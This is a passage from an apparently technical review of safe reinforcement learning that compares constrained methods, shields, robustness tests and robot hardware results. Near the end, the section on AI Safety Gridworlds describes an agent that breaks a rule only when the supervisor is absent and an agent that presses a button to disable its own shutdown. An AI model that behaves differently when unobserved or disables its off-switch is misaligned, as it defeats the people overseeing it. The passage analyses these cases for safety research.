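The percentages exaggerate some of the differences between constrained methods, because any cost above 25 counts as unsafe, however small the excess. The PID version failed five times, each with a cost between 25.2 and 26.5. If the pass mark were 28, PPO-Lagrangian and the PID version would both pass all 24 cases, FOCOPS would pass 23, P3O 22 and CRPO 21. The figures for plain PPO, the fixed penalty and the Sauté budget wouldn't change. The reliable distinction is therefore between the five methods that steer towards the limit and the three that don't do so effectively.

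Wins have a similar problem. FOCOPS had the highest return of the constrained methods on the easiest goal task, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was over the limit, so the win went to PPO-Lagrangian with 34.3. P3O won the hardest version of the six-legged task with a return of 0.1, while the other methods that met the limit earned 0.0. FOCOPS also passed all 12 legged-robot cases, in several by hardly moving. On the easiest hazard path it earned 877, while P3O earned 9,137.

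The Sauté budget did surprisingly badly after its success on Sootla and colleagues' pendulum. Its proof requires an infinite penalty, but CRAX used a penalty of 1 per step once the budget was used up. On the easiest goal task, a penalty of 5 left a cost of 92.8. A penalty of 20 cut the cost to 12.2 but made the return negative. Changing how the program discounted the budget had a similar all-or-nothing effect. None of the settings tried on that task gave both a positive return and a cost under 25.

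Final scores also omit violations during training. On the easiest humanoid speed task, all four constrained methods met the limit at the end, but all except FOCOPS exceeded it during training. P3O learned fastest on average but broke the limit most, and its average overshoot on that task was larger than the whole budget. The PID version overshot less than PPO-Lagrangian in every task where either exceeded the limit. This is better evidence for PID control than Sootla and colleagues' tests gave, at least for reducing violations during learning.

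Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the return more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. This matches the theory, in which the best achievable return is a concave function of the limit.

### How many seeds, and which settings

A random seed fixes the chance events in a training run, such as the network's starting weights. To find out how many seeds a fair comparison needs, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on each of the easiest tasks and calculated how uncertain the average score would be with fewer. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and it narrowed slowly after that. On the hardest tasks, the interval was still around ±30% with 20 seeds because an agent occasionally learned nothing useful.

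Using few seeds can also make results look more certain than they are. On the arm and block-pushing tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs gave similar results by chance. Several of the small-grid comparisons used three to ten runs, and OmniSafe's benchmark script uses five. Differences of 10% or 20% in results from so few runs may mean very little.

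Settings unrelated to safety can matter even more. The main CRAX results use a PPO clip range of ε = 0.3, taken from software tuned for unconstrained walking. Tomilin and colleagues then varied the clip range on the easiest block-pushing task, with three seeds and 300 million steps per run, and got these returns:

| Method | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 74.7 | 81.2 |
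| PPO with PID multiplier | 31.4 | 75.3 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 66.7 | 82.1 |

FOCOPS, which doesn't use the clip, earned a return of 50.3. This was higher than the returns of all three PPO-based methods with the clip at 0.3, but lower than their returns at 0.2 and 0.1. The costs of the PPO-based methods stayed between 24.6 and 25.9 throughout. Three seeds are few for this task, but a gain of more than 100% in all three methods is too large and consistent to be due to chance. A larger bonus for random behaviour raised returns almost as much, probably because the policies had been settling on a poor strategy too early.

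In longer runs, changing one FOCOPS setting raised its return on this task from 52.8 to 71.2. On the arm task, a clip range of 0.1 raised only P3O above FOCOPS. Tuning therefore doesn't simply reverse the ranking, but PPO-Lagrangian's low returns in the summary table come partly from a default setting, and the count of six wins for FOCOPS against two for PPO-Lagrangian is weak evidence of which algorithm is better.

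In the same sweeps, PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the cost limit on the goal and block-pushing tasks under all but one configuration. A multiplier seems to control average cost under a wide range of settings, while the return depends on how well the underlying learner works.

### Learning from images

All of these agents received exact numerical readings of their own state and of nearby objects. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on 64×64-pixel colour images. In five of the eight tasks at the easiest level, no method learned anything useful. Plain PPO, which has no constraint, failed too, so the difficulty was in learning to see and move at all rather than in satisfying the constraint.

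In the other three tasks, all with the rolling robot, camera input did make the constrained methods less reliable at meeting the limit. Every method also earned less reward with a camera on the robot than with numerical readings, and even less with an external camera. A gridworld agent that reads its own coordinates avoids this difficulty, so its safety record is not evidence of how it would cope with a camera.

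### Shields on a pendulum and a drone

Neither CRAX nor the OmniSafe results include shields. To build a shield for continuous movement, an engineer needs a control invariant set. This is a set of states from which the machine can always remain safe, like the winning region for Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, computed such sets for a pendulum with two state variables and for a drone with six, which moves only in a vertical plane. Their shield allows an action only if every state that could follow it, under any disturbance within a fixed bound, is in the set. They tested three ways of enforcing this: replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one, moving it to the nearest safe one (projection), and masking. They combined each with five learning algorithms, two of them versions of PPO, and ran every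 combination with ten random seeds.

No shielded agent left the safe set, while the unshielded learners still broke the rule after training had converged. The shielded agents also started with higher returns and converged at least as fast. This agrees with the small-grid results of Pranger and Könighofer, where PPO learned quickly once a shield kept it out of the lava. However, the drone's reward is highest when it hovers at a fixed point inside the safe set, so behavior that keeps it safe mostly also earns it more reward. The experiment doesn't show how much a shield would reduce returns on a task that rewards risk.

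On the drone, random replacement gave higher average returns than projection or masking. Adding a constant penalty whenever the shield changed an action gave the highest returns overall, above even the average of the unshielded learners, with the fewest interventions. Krasowski and colleagues also found that training on the executed action instead of the proposed one clearly harmed PPO, as expected from the theory of shields.

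Masking is easy on a grid with four moves but awkward when actions are continuous. Krasowski and colleagues shrink the range of actions to fit inside the safe range, keeping the same centre. If a motor accepts commands from −30 to 30 and only those from −10 to 10 are safe, a command of 15 becomes 5. If commands from −10 to 30 are safe, the smaller range must still be centred on zero, so the agent can use only −10 to 10, which is half of the safe range. This may partly explain why masking did well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the drone.

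Projection places actions exactly on the edge of what is safe, where small rounding errors can leave the program with no solution. Several such actions in a row can also leave the agent with very few safe options. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineer already has the necessary equations.

They argue that the results probably carry over to real systems, because engineers often describe a complex machine with a simple model plus a disturbance term. That holds only while the real disturbances stay within the assumed bound. Their method of checking actions also takes too much computation for machines with many more state variables. Their experiments include no penalty for unsafe states and no constrained method, so they don't show whether a shield does better than PPO-Lagrangian.

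### A shield that learns the dynamics

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (February 2026) compares a shield with constrained methods on continuous tasks. The shield uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of uncertainty to each prediction. The program learns this model from experience and uses it to predict the range of states the machine could reach if it took the proposed action and then switched to a backup controller. The shield allows the action if the whole predicted range is safe and the machine ends up inside the invariant set.

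The table shows five of the ten tasks, with the average return followed by the probability of staying safe at the end of training, over five runs. The second column is for an existing shield that receives the exact dynamics.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | Shield with exact dynamics | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, target speed | 30.7; 100% | 65.1; 100% | 152.0; 98.0% | 171.0; 81.1% |
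| Car on a hill | 91.3; 100% | 81.2; 100% | −30.4; 99.5% | 73.2; 88.4% |
| Obstacle course 2 | 22.9; 100% | 20.2; 100% | 15.3; 93.9% | 34.2; 0% |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0; 100% | 22.8; 100% | 22.9; 97.4% | 22.9; 0% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000; 100% | 1,000; 100% | 1,005; 97.6% | 624; 0% |

Among the methods that were perfectly safe, the learned shield had the highest return in seven of the ten tasks, counting ties. With only five runs, some of those leads are much smaller than their uncertainty. On the third obstacle course, for example, the learned shield's return was 4.69 with a standard error of 6.40, compared with 4.28 for the shield with exact dynamics.

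The researchers say they struggled to find a fair comparison. Their shield starts with a backup controller and an invariant set, which CPO and PPO-Lagrangian don't have. The shields with exact dynamics use more information than theirs but can't handle random disturbances or noisy sensors, so the researchers removed the disturbances and noise when testing those shields. The comparison also omits unconstrained PPO, and the shielded agent learns with a different algorithm, A2C. A difference in results between this agent and PPO-Lagrangian could therefore come from the shield, the extra information it starts with or the learning algorithm.

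PPO-Lagrangian's driving results also look suspicious. It never kept to the speed limit, even though CPO did so in 97.4% of episodes and earned the same return, so obeying the limit barely reduced the return. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian was the most dependable method. Its multiplier or cost limit probably had little effect in the driving runs, so they are a poor guide to what the method can do.

The hopping robot's perfect safety score is misleading, because the shield stepped in at every one of the 1,000 steps and the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot has 11 state variables and earns 1 per step for staying upright, plus a reward for moving forward. Its return was exactly 1,000, which it would also earn by standing still. The researchers conclude that the method depends on a good backup controller and a large invariant set, and that finding such sets for complex machines is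 still an open problem.

### Planning problems with known answers

Industrial planners also make continuous choices, such as how much to produce, store or ship. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) built nine environments of this kind and tested eight constrained methods, including CPO, P3O, FOCOPS and TRPO-Lagrangian. The eight did not include PPO or PPO-Lagrangian.

Most of these problems are deterministic, so a commercial solver can compute the best plan that satisfies every constraint. Ramanujam and colleagues call a result reasonable if the return is within 35% of the optimum and the violation cost is below 25. At least one method achieved this in five of eight case studies, including inventory management and power station scheduling. No method achieved it in the other three, which involved blending liquids and assigning production tasks to equipment.

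Those three problems have abrupt boundaries. For example, if the stock of an ingredient falls just short of the smallest permitted batch, the task produces nothing. Gradient methods such as PPO learn by making small changes in the direction that improves results, but in these problems a small change can have no effect or ruin the plan. TRPO-Lagrangian did best overall but stayed within the cost budget in only five of the eight cases. P3O, which was most often the best method in CRAX, was never the best here.

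### Comparing the rankings with those from small grids

Some findings from gridworlds carry over to these benchmarks. PPO without a safety mechanism usually earns a high return but breaks the safety rule, whether the rule is to avoid lava or to stay under a speed limit. A penalty weight that suits one task fails on another. A shield prevents violations from the start of training if it is given a good safety model, but not if it has to learn the model.

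The constrained methods did better in CRAX than on the small bridge grid. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned no reward on the grid, while in CRAX PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 23 of 24 cases and usually learned some of the task. One reason is that training was longer in CRAX, and another is probably the kind of limit. A few episodes are enough to tell whether average cost is above or below 25, but an accident rate of 1%, as on the bridge grid, is much harder to estimate. PPO-Lagrangian's results in CRAX are therefore weak evidence that it can keep rare, serious accidents below a strict limit.

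The ranking of constrained methods changes even between robot benchmarks. P3O earned almost no reward on navigation tasks in OmniSafe's results but won more cases than any other method in CRAX. The tasks, settings and amount of training all differed, so it isn't possible to tell which caused the change. Tomilin and colleagues closely matched one task between the two systems, a four-legged robot with a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian reached a return of about 3,000 in both, with a cost near 25, so the simulators themselves are unlikely to be the main cause.

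No adequate common test compares shields with constrained methods. The shields that did best on grids need a finite list of states, and the large robot benchmarks include no shields. The two kinds of study also measure safety differently. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report the chance of any violation in an episode, while CRAX reports the average cost. The rolling robot in CRAX has only two action variables, so it would be a natural place to compare a shield with PPO-Lagrangian, giving both the same knowledge of the dynamics and reporting both measures of safety.

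## Tests with faulty models, sensors and safety rules

In most of the comparisons so far, every method had a correct cost signal and an accurate view of the state, and the exact shields also had a correct model. An engineer can't count on any of these outside a simulator. A smaller group of experiments removes one of these conditions. The fault makes no measurable difference in some of them, but in others an agent's cost rises from almost zero to 184.

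### A slip rate of 5% instead of 1%

Suppose a short path runs beside a drop for four cells. The agent can slip over the edge at each cell, and it can't turn back once it has started. A detour avoids the drop. The agent earns an average reward of 0.90 on the short path and 0.70 on the detour. The permitted chance of a fall is 5%. In the designer's safety model, the agent slips on 1% of moves, but the true rate is 5%.

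The shield calculates a risk of 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, and allows the short path. The true risk is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. PPO learns to take the short path because it gives more reward, so the shielded agent falls almost four times as often as the rule permits. A shield with a risk allowance makes the same mistake, because it deducts about one percentage point per cell when it should deduct about five. Neither shield counts falls, so the error lasts until somebody corrects the model.

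PPO-Lagrangian makes no assumption about slipping. If it trains in the true environment with the earlier settings (η = 0.5 and 100 episodes per update), the multiplier passes the critical value of 1.08 after 16 updates and about 300 falls. The fall rate then averages 5%.

That advantage disappears if the agent trains in a simulator with the wrong slip rate. The short path appears to meet the limit in the simulator, so the multiplier stays at zero and the agent falls 18.5% of the time outside it. A fixed penalty fails in the same way. With a weight of 3 and the same average returns in both settings, the short path scores 0.78 in the simulator and 0.34 outside it.

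An error in the 1% figure is fairly easy to detect. In 100 test moves, the chance of four or more slips is 74% if the true rate is 5%, and under 2% if it is 1%. Showing that the path is safe enough takes much longer, because the path meets the 5% limit only if the slip rate is below about 1.27%. If the true rate is 1%, ruling out rates above that threshold with 95% confidence takes roughly 5,000 test moves using a standard normal approximation, or about 245,000 using Hoeffding's inequality, which makes fewer assumptions.

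### Shields built from limited data

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to build a shield from a fixed set of recorded experience. The program starts with only the unsafe states and the possible moves. Like the robust shield of Brorholt and colleagues, it judges each action by the worst case within its estimated ranges.

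The margin on each side of an estimate is √(ln(2/δ)/2N), where N is the number of times the action appears in the data and δ is the permitted chance that the true value lies outside the range. The program divides a total δ of 10% among all possible transitions. On the 8 × 8 Frozen Lake grid, if each move has three possible outcomes, there are 768 transitions. An action then needs about 120 recorded tries before its margin falls to 20 percentage points, and about 48,000 before it falls to 1 point.

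Galesloot and colleagues added the shield to two existing offline methods, neither of which was PPO, and repeated every experiment 1,000 times. They reported the average return and the average return of the worst ten runs, which mostly reflects unlucky data.

- In Pacman, with about 118,000 states, the worst ten shielded runs still had a higher average return than all the unshielded runs together, at every size of dataset.
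- In Frozen Lake, agents with little data and a shield avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal. Without the shield, they also missed the goal and sometimes chose unsafe actions.
- In Wet Chicken, a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall. The shield generally improved the worst runs there too.
- In randomly generated problems, shielded agents started with returns slightly below zero, because many of the available actions carried some risk of a trap.

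With enough data, the shielded and unshielded methods tended to reach similar returns. This suggests that a shield is most useful when data is scarce, provided it accounts for its own uncertainty. Galesloot and colleagues warn that a shield can miss real dangers if its uncertainty ranges are too narrow, and that very wide ranges make it too cautious.

The results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. The risk threshold was 20% in three of the four tasks, which is very permissive. In Pacman it was 1%, but margins this wide make a 1% worst-case risk almost impossible to establish. The shield there probably relied mostly on its fallback, which allows the actions closest to the threshold and isn't covered by the theorem. The researchers also judged safety by whether returns were negative, but an agent with a positive average return can still have accidents.

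### Robots with changed mass and friction

Constrained policies face a similar problem when the environment differs from the one they trained in. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) trained simulated robots to move around without exceeding a cost limit. They tested each policy with 64 combinations of mass and friction, each between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original value.

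Some of the robots trained with noise, which replaced part of every action with a random one. The table gives the cost without noise and with a noise weight of 0.29, first under the worst combination and then averaged over all 64.

| Task | Cost limit | No noise | Noise weight 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard | 5 | 805; 317 | 3.2; 0.1 |
| Five hazards | 8 | 863; 269 | 96; 18 |
| Eight hazards and eight vases | 25 | 537; 89 | 859; 168 |

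Without noise, the average cost was far above the limit in all three tasks. Noise during training seems to have brought it within the limit in the first task, lowered it in the second and raised it in the third. However, each figure comes from a single batch of policies, and Zubia and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about which noise weight is best. Two policies they list with no added disturbance had worst-case costs of 805 and 147 in the first task, and 537 and 893 in the third. Chance could therefore explain much of the apparent effect of noise. The harm from changed dynamics is clearer, because it appears in every task.

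They also used these policies as backups for a new agent learning to reach a goal. The backup took over as soon as the new agent incurred any cost. In the five-hazard task, with the robot 50% heavier and friction halved, the noise-trained backup cut the excess cost of the first round of training by nearly 100% compared with learning from scratch. But a policy that is robust on its own can be a poor backup. In the one-hazard task, the policy with a worst-case cost of 3.2 gave the new agent very little protection under the least favourable dynamics.

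### When the agent sees only part of the state

A shield can still guarantee safety when the agent doesn't know exactly which state it is in. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), the program tracks every state the agent might be in, given its past actions and observations. The shield allows an action only if the agent can stay safe afterward, whichever of the possible states it ends up in.

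Suppose the agent could be in column 1 or 2, a move east covers one or two cells, and there is a drop in column 4. The shield blocks the move because an agent in column 2 might travel two cells and fall. It does so even if the agent is almost certainly in column 1, since the method uses no probabilities. The designer must list every possible transition but doesn't have to know how likely each one is.

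The experiments used six tasks, mostly on small grids. The main results are for REINFORCE, an older method related to PPO. The table gives the average number of violations over 5,000 episodes.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield suddenly removed | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield gradually removed | 27 | 5 |

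The third row shows that an agent can come to depend on its shield, as expected when the network gets no training on blocked actions. Removing the shield gradually lets the agent learn from the penalties for unsafe choices while the shield still blocks most of them. Carr and colleagues report the same general pattern for four other learners, including PPO.

In one of their tests, set in a maze of traps, a shielded agent that received only its observations earned much more reward than an unshielded agent that also received the list of states it might be in and the shield's list of allowed actions. At least for REINFORCE in this maze, enforcing the list of allowed actions helped more than supplying it, so the shielded agent's advantage did not come only from extra information.

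The extra caution can reduce performance. In one task, a rover had to reach a goal without running out of fuel. When episodes were very short, unshielded agents often reached the goal by taking the risk, while the shield kept sending the rover back to recharge. The guarantee also assumes that observations may be incomplete but are never wrong. A false reading could remove the agent's true position from the list, and the shield would then check the wrong states.

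### Small errors in what PPO-Lagrangian observes

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, tested how much wrong readings harm a constrained policy. They trained PPO-Lagrangian with a PID multiplier on six simulated robot tasks, then altered only the readings that the policy received, by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots.

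The researchers chose the alterations to do harm, so the results show bad cases rather than the effect of ordinary noise. The table gives the highest cost under three kinds of alteration. The last two columns cover policies trained with harmful alterations.

| Task | Normal cost | Cost with altered readings | Altered, after special training | Return lost through special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
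| Car, running | 0.2 | 184 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Drone, running | 0.0 | 79 | 13 | 24% |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1.3 | 121 | 5.3 | 12% |
| Car, circling | 1.3 | 89 | 9.0 | 40% |
| Drone, circling | 4.6 | 29 | 11 | 56% |
| Four-legged robot, circling | 4.5 | 81 | 9.0 | 35% |

In every task, a policy that looked safe became unsafe. The car's return rose from 561 to 625 while its cost rose from almost zero to 184, so an operator who watched only the return would have seen an improvement.

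Liu and colleagues explain why reward and danger can rise together. No policy within the cost limit earns a higher return than the best permitted policy, so any error that pushes the return above that level also pushes the cost over the limit. The best constrained policy also tends to leave no margin for mistakes because it uses its whole cost allowance, like the mixture of routes that falls in exactly 5% of episodes.

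The size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of error. One type of alteration, designed to change the running car's actions as much as possible in risky situations, raised the cost only to 3.7. Ordinary sensor noise would probably do much less damage than the figures in the table suggest. However, training the car with random noise barely protected it against the worst alterations, which still produced a cost of 184.

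Special training reduced the cost in every task but also lowered the return under normal conditions, by more than half for the circling drone. Liu and colleagues say such training takes a lot of computation and may be unstable on complex problems. They also prove an upper limit on the extra cost. The limit shrinks as the errors get smaller and as the policy reacts less sharply to its readings, but like CPO's bound, it is too loose to certify a policy. With γ = 0.99, errors of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 1, it allows an extra cost of about 20,800, although the discounted total can't exceed 100 at a cost of 1 per step.

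### Noisy sensors and a rule without inertia

Sensors also fail by accident. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recommend giving such failures a probability in the safety model, because assuming that sensors never fail is too optimistic and assuming that they always fail would leave the agent with nothing useful to do. The designer must then also estimate this probability accurately, since an error in it has the same consequences as an error in the slip rate.

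Reweighting logic shields use a sensor's uncertainty directly. A shield that only rejects unsafe actions must first round the reading to "fire" or "no fire", so it would let the agent walk into a cell with a 40% chance of fire.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* compares the two approaches in six settings, covering a grid with fires, a Pacman game and a simulated racing car. All agents learned with PPO, over five runs. The scores below are averages over the six settings, with violations scaled so that lower is better.

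| Agent | Perfect sensors | Noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a rejecting shield | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| PPO with a reweighting shield and a safety penalty | 0.34 | 0.33 |

PPO without a shield or safety sensors scored 0.78. The reweighting shield did better than the rejecting one, but the gap was just as large with perfect sensors, so noise explains almost none of it. The noisy sensors were more than 99% accurate, which made this a very mild test of sensor noise.

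The racing car's safety rule has a more serious fault. It is based on sensors that detect grass in front and to each side, but leaves out the car's speed. Even with perfect sensors, enforcing this incomplete rule with the rejecting shield made the car less safe than using PPO without a shield. Violation scores on the two tracks were 0.84 and 0.67 with the shield, compared with 0.60 and 0.55 without it. The researchers explain that because a car has inertia, an agent must be able to depart from the rule slightly to learn to stay on the track.

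The agent that combined reweighting with a safety penalty scored 0.21 and 0.17. The penalty accounted for most of this result, since an agent trained with the penalty alone scored 0.14 and 0.20, while one trained with reweighting alone scored 0.58 and 0.32. In the first fire grid, where the rule covers everything that matters, reweighting alone brought violations down to zero, while the penalty alone left a score of 0.52. The case for enforcing a rule strictly is therefore stronger when the rule is more complete.

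Looking more steps ahead can fix some faulty rules, but the computation grows quickly. In Pacman, extending the rule from one step to three cut the violation score from 0.82 to 0.57 but raised the time per evaluation from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. With four steps, each evaluation took 27 seconds.

### Harm that nobody wrote down

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper from DeepMind, studies harms that the agent's instructions leave out. It introduces a set of grids no larger than 10 × 10, some of which have two scores. The agent sees the reward and learns from it, while a hidden performance measure tracks how well the agent does what the designer wanted.

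In one grid, a box stands between the agent and its goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses five of these grids, lists a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for each step. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can move it again, while a slightly longer route leaves it where the agent could push it back.

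| Route | Reward the agent sees | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box into the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Take the longer route | 43 | 43 |

PPO learns from the first column, so it should push the box into the corner. If the designer didn't anticipate this problem, none of the three safety mechanisms changes the result, even with perfect sensors, exact probabilities and unlimited training. The penalty subtracts nothing because no violation is recorded. The measured cost is zero on both routes, so the Lagrange multiplier stays at zero. The shield doesn't block the push because a cornered box isn't on its list of unsafe states.

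This problem is easy to solve once someone has specified the harm. Any penalty above 2 makes the longer route better, a cost limit of zero rules out pushing the box into the corner, and a shield can block the push. The hard part is anticipating harm to the box and to everything else the agent might damage.

Another grid has a supervisor who is present in half the episodes. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there, and it loses 30 points for stepping on a forbidden tile only if the supervisor is present. Crossing the tile when the supervisor is absent earns a visible reward of 47 but a hidden score of 17. A constrained method whose cost signal came from this supervisor could learn to cross only in the unwatched episodes. Its recorded cost would then be zero, even though it broke the rule in half the episodes.

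In a third grid, the agent has to pass a cell that has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode, which represents a human switching it off. A button off the direct route disables this mechanism. If the direct route takes 10 steps, using the button earns more reward on average unless it adds about 70 steps, because a stopped agent misses the goal and loses up to 100 points in step penalties. The grid's designers wanted the agent to leave the button alone. A shield could forbid pressing it, but only if the shield's designer recognised the button as a problem.

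Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden measures. The researchers expected this, since neither algorithm had any way to account for goals left out of the visible reward. They describe the grids as "minimal safety checks", because an algorithm that fails on something so simple is unlikely to be safe in more complicated settings. Passing these checks would be much weaker evidence of safety than failing them is of danger.

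One response is to penalize disruption without naming particular harms. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tests a method of this kind called AUP, which discourages actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals. In one example, the reward ignores fragile green patterns on a grid. An agent trained on that reward destroys them on its way to the goal, while the AUP agent leaves them intact. However, Leike and colleagues point out that an agent that tries to keep the world as it would have been without it may avoid its task or undo its work afterwards.

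*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* gives newer agents a written description of each grid, without any safety objectives, and has them discover what is dangerous through experience. A one-bit warning is much easier to provide than a full cost function, but someone or something still has to recognise the harm to send it.

### Testing the same faults on one grid

The experiments in this section use different tasks, learners and measures of safety, so their results can't be used to rank the methods by robustness. Together with the worked examples, they indicate how each family of methods fails.

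| Fault | Penalty or multiplier | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| The safety model is wrong | Not affected if the agent trains in the true environment | Allows dangerous actions or blocks harmless ones |
| The environment changes after training | The policy may exceed its limit | Still works only if the model allows for the change |
| The agent sees only part of the state | No guarantee | Can keep its guarantee by considering every possible state, at some loss of return |
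| The readings are wrong | Cost can rise sharply | May check the wrong state |
| The rule leaves out a harm | No protection | No protection |

Testing all of these faults on the same agents would take little compute in a small grid. Solving a set of linear equations gives a policy's exact chance of a fall, and a different slip rate changes only the numbers in those equations, so a laptop could check a trained agent at a hundred slip rates in seconds.

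The same equations can include random sensor errors. If the sensor sometimes reports a neighbouring cell, the agent's action probabilities in each cell become a weighted average of its probabilities for the cells that the sensor might report. Faults that last for several steps, such as glare on a camera, need one more variable to record whether the fault is present, which doubles the number of equations. To test for harm that the written rules miss, the researcher can leave one kind of hazard out of the reward, the cost and the shield's list, then count how often the agent enters it.

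## Results from physical robots and language-model training

On a physical robot, the faults from the previous section can all occur together, but constrained policies have kept joint angles, torques and energy use within limits. In two studies they also did better than plain PPO on the same hardware. Nearly all of these limits protect the robot rather than people. With language models, the main difficulty is the cost signal, because another model has to judge whether text is harmful.

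### Joint limits on walking robots

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking controllers for seven simulated robots, using three reward terms and 11 constraints. They also ran controllers on two real four-legged robots and recorded about 25 minutes of outdoor sensor data from one, Raibo. Each joint constraint set a limit of 2.5% on the average share of the robot's 12 joints outside the permitted range. On hardware, the average shares were 0.7% for joint angle, 0.1% for joint velocity and 0.2% for torque.

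The researchers checked only these three constraints outdoors, because the robot's sensors measure them directly. They didn't report the cost for contact between the robot's body and the ground, which would be more informative about falls. They used TRPO instead of PPO because they found it more stable.

Their baseline, a controller trained on rewards alone, ran only in simulation. They tuned its 12 reward terms for Raibo, then reused the weights on a robot twice as heavy, where it followed commands much less accurately. The constrained controller handled the same change well. This fits the theory that a penalty weight tuned for one problem does not suit the next, but it is evidence about engineering effort, not accidents.

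*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) adds constraints to PPO by changing only a few lines of code. When the robot breaks a constraint, the program reduces its present and future rewards in proportion to the size of the violation, up to a set maximum. For example, if the maximum reduction is 25% and a joint exceeds its torque limit by half as much as in the worst recent violation, the robot loses 12.5% of its present and future reward.

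This is a softer form of the early termination that Sun and colleagues studied. It had to be softer because the robot had more than 60 constraint terms, and an untrained robot always violates some of them. In simulation, agents that lost all future reward whenever they violated a constraint learned nothing.

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the method on a real Solo-12 robot, with 160 attempts per version: policies from four training runs each made ten attempts at each of four obstacles. One version succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Another, which also treated following the speed command as a constraint, succeeded in 90.6% but exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time. Some failures were not accidents, because the first, more cautious version often did not attempt to climb the stairs sideways. The researchers did not run plain PPO on the robot. External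 cameras tracked the robot's position so that the robot could look up the shape of the terrain.

### Policies that are safe only in the simulator

Domain randomisation, a common way to prepare a policy for hardware, varies the simulator's physics during training. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a constraint that holds on average across these simulators also holds on a real robot. The robot, a four-legged Go1, received a cost of 1 at any step where a joint entered the outermost part of its range. A policy trained using PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it on the robot.

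Their remedy is to predict the next state at each step under several versions of the physics and add λ times the variance of the predictions to the cost, where λ is a fixed setting, not a Lagrange multiplier. If the variance is 0.02 and λ is 10, the step's cost rises by 0.2 even if no joint is near its limit. The policy therefore learns to avoid movements that the simulator can't predict well.

With this change, the PPO policy met the limit on the Go1, where each policy had ten trials. A separate experiment used a different learner on a remote-controlled race car, with five trials per policy. Simply setting a stricter limit in simulation didn't work on the car. Even with a limit of zero, the real car exceeded its budget, because training had failed to find a policy that met the zero limit.

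As and colleagues prove that the policy is safe on the real system if the added cost is at least as large as the harm that simulator errors could cause. Nobody can check that condition from simulation alone. In practice, they recommend starting with a large λ and lowering it on the robot until the measured cost approaches the limit.

### Plain PPO on the same hardware

*PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared constrained and plain PPO on a robot arm that had to fit a gear onto a shaft. Its method combines a Lagrange multiplier with a penalty on the square of any excess cost. The constraint allowed the contact force to exceed 15 newtons in fewer than 0.2% of cases. Over 20 hardware tests, the constrained policy succeeded 80% of the time and plain PPO 30%. If each policy had 20 tests, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

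The average peak force was 28.7 newtons with the constraint and 53.4 without it. A version with a steadier multiplier lowered the average to 21.5. These figures cover only successful trials, about six for plain PPO, and the failed trials may have had higher peak forces. All three averages are well above the 15-newton threshold. A short peak could still satisfy the rule, which allows the force to exceed the threshold for 0.2% of the assembly, or about 0.02 seconds out of 11, but Ding and colleagues don't report how long it did so on hardware.

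Results also depend on the random seed. In a simulated walking task, only one of five seeds met every limit throughout the final stage of training. With the steadier multiplier, two did. Repeated hardware tests of a single policy can't measure this variation.

In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran PPO-Lagrangian and plain PPO on BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid robot. Over ten runs of ten seconds, PPO-Lagrangian used 1.7 watts on average, against a limit of 2.5, while plain PPO used 3.9. The researchers chose runs with similar walking speeds, so slower walking doesn't explain the difference. But the constraints covered energy use and step symmetry, neither of which is a form of harm.

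Huang and colleagues also tried a constraint against the robot's limbs striking each other, which is more directly related to safety. In simulation, none of the algorithms they tested with it brought these collisions within the limit. They suspect the network couldn't easily infer the positions of the robot's body parts from joint angles. The policy they put on the robot did not have this constraint.

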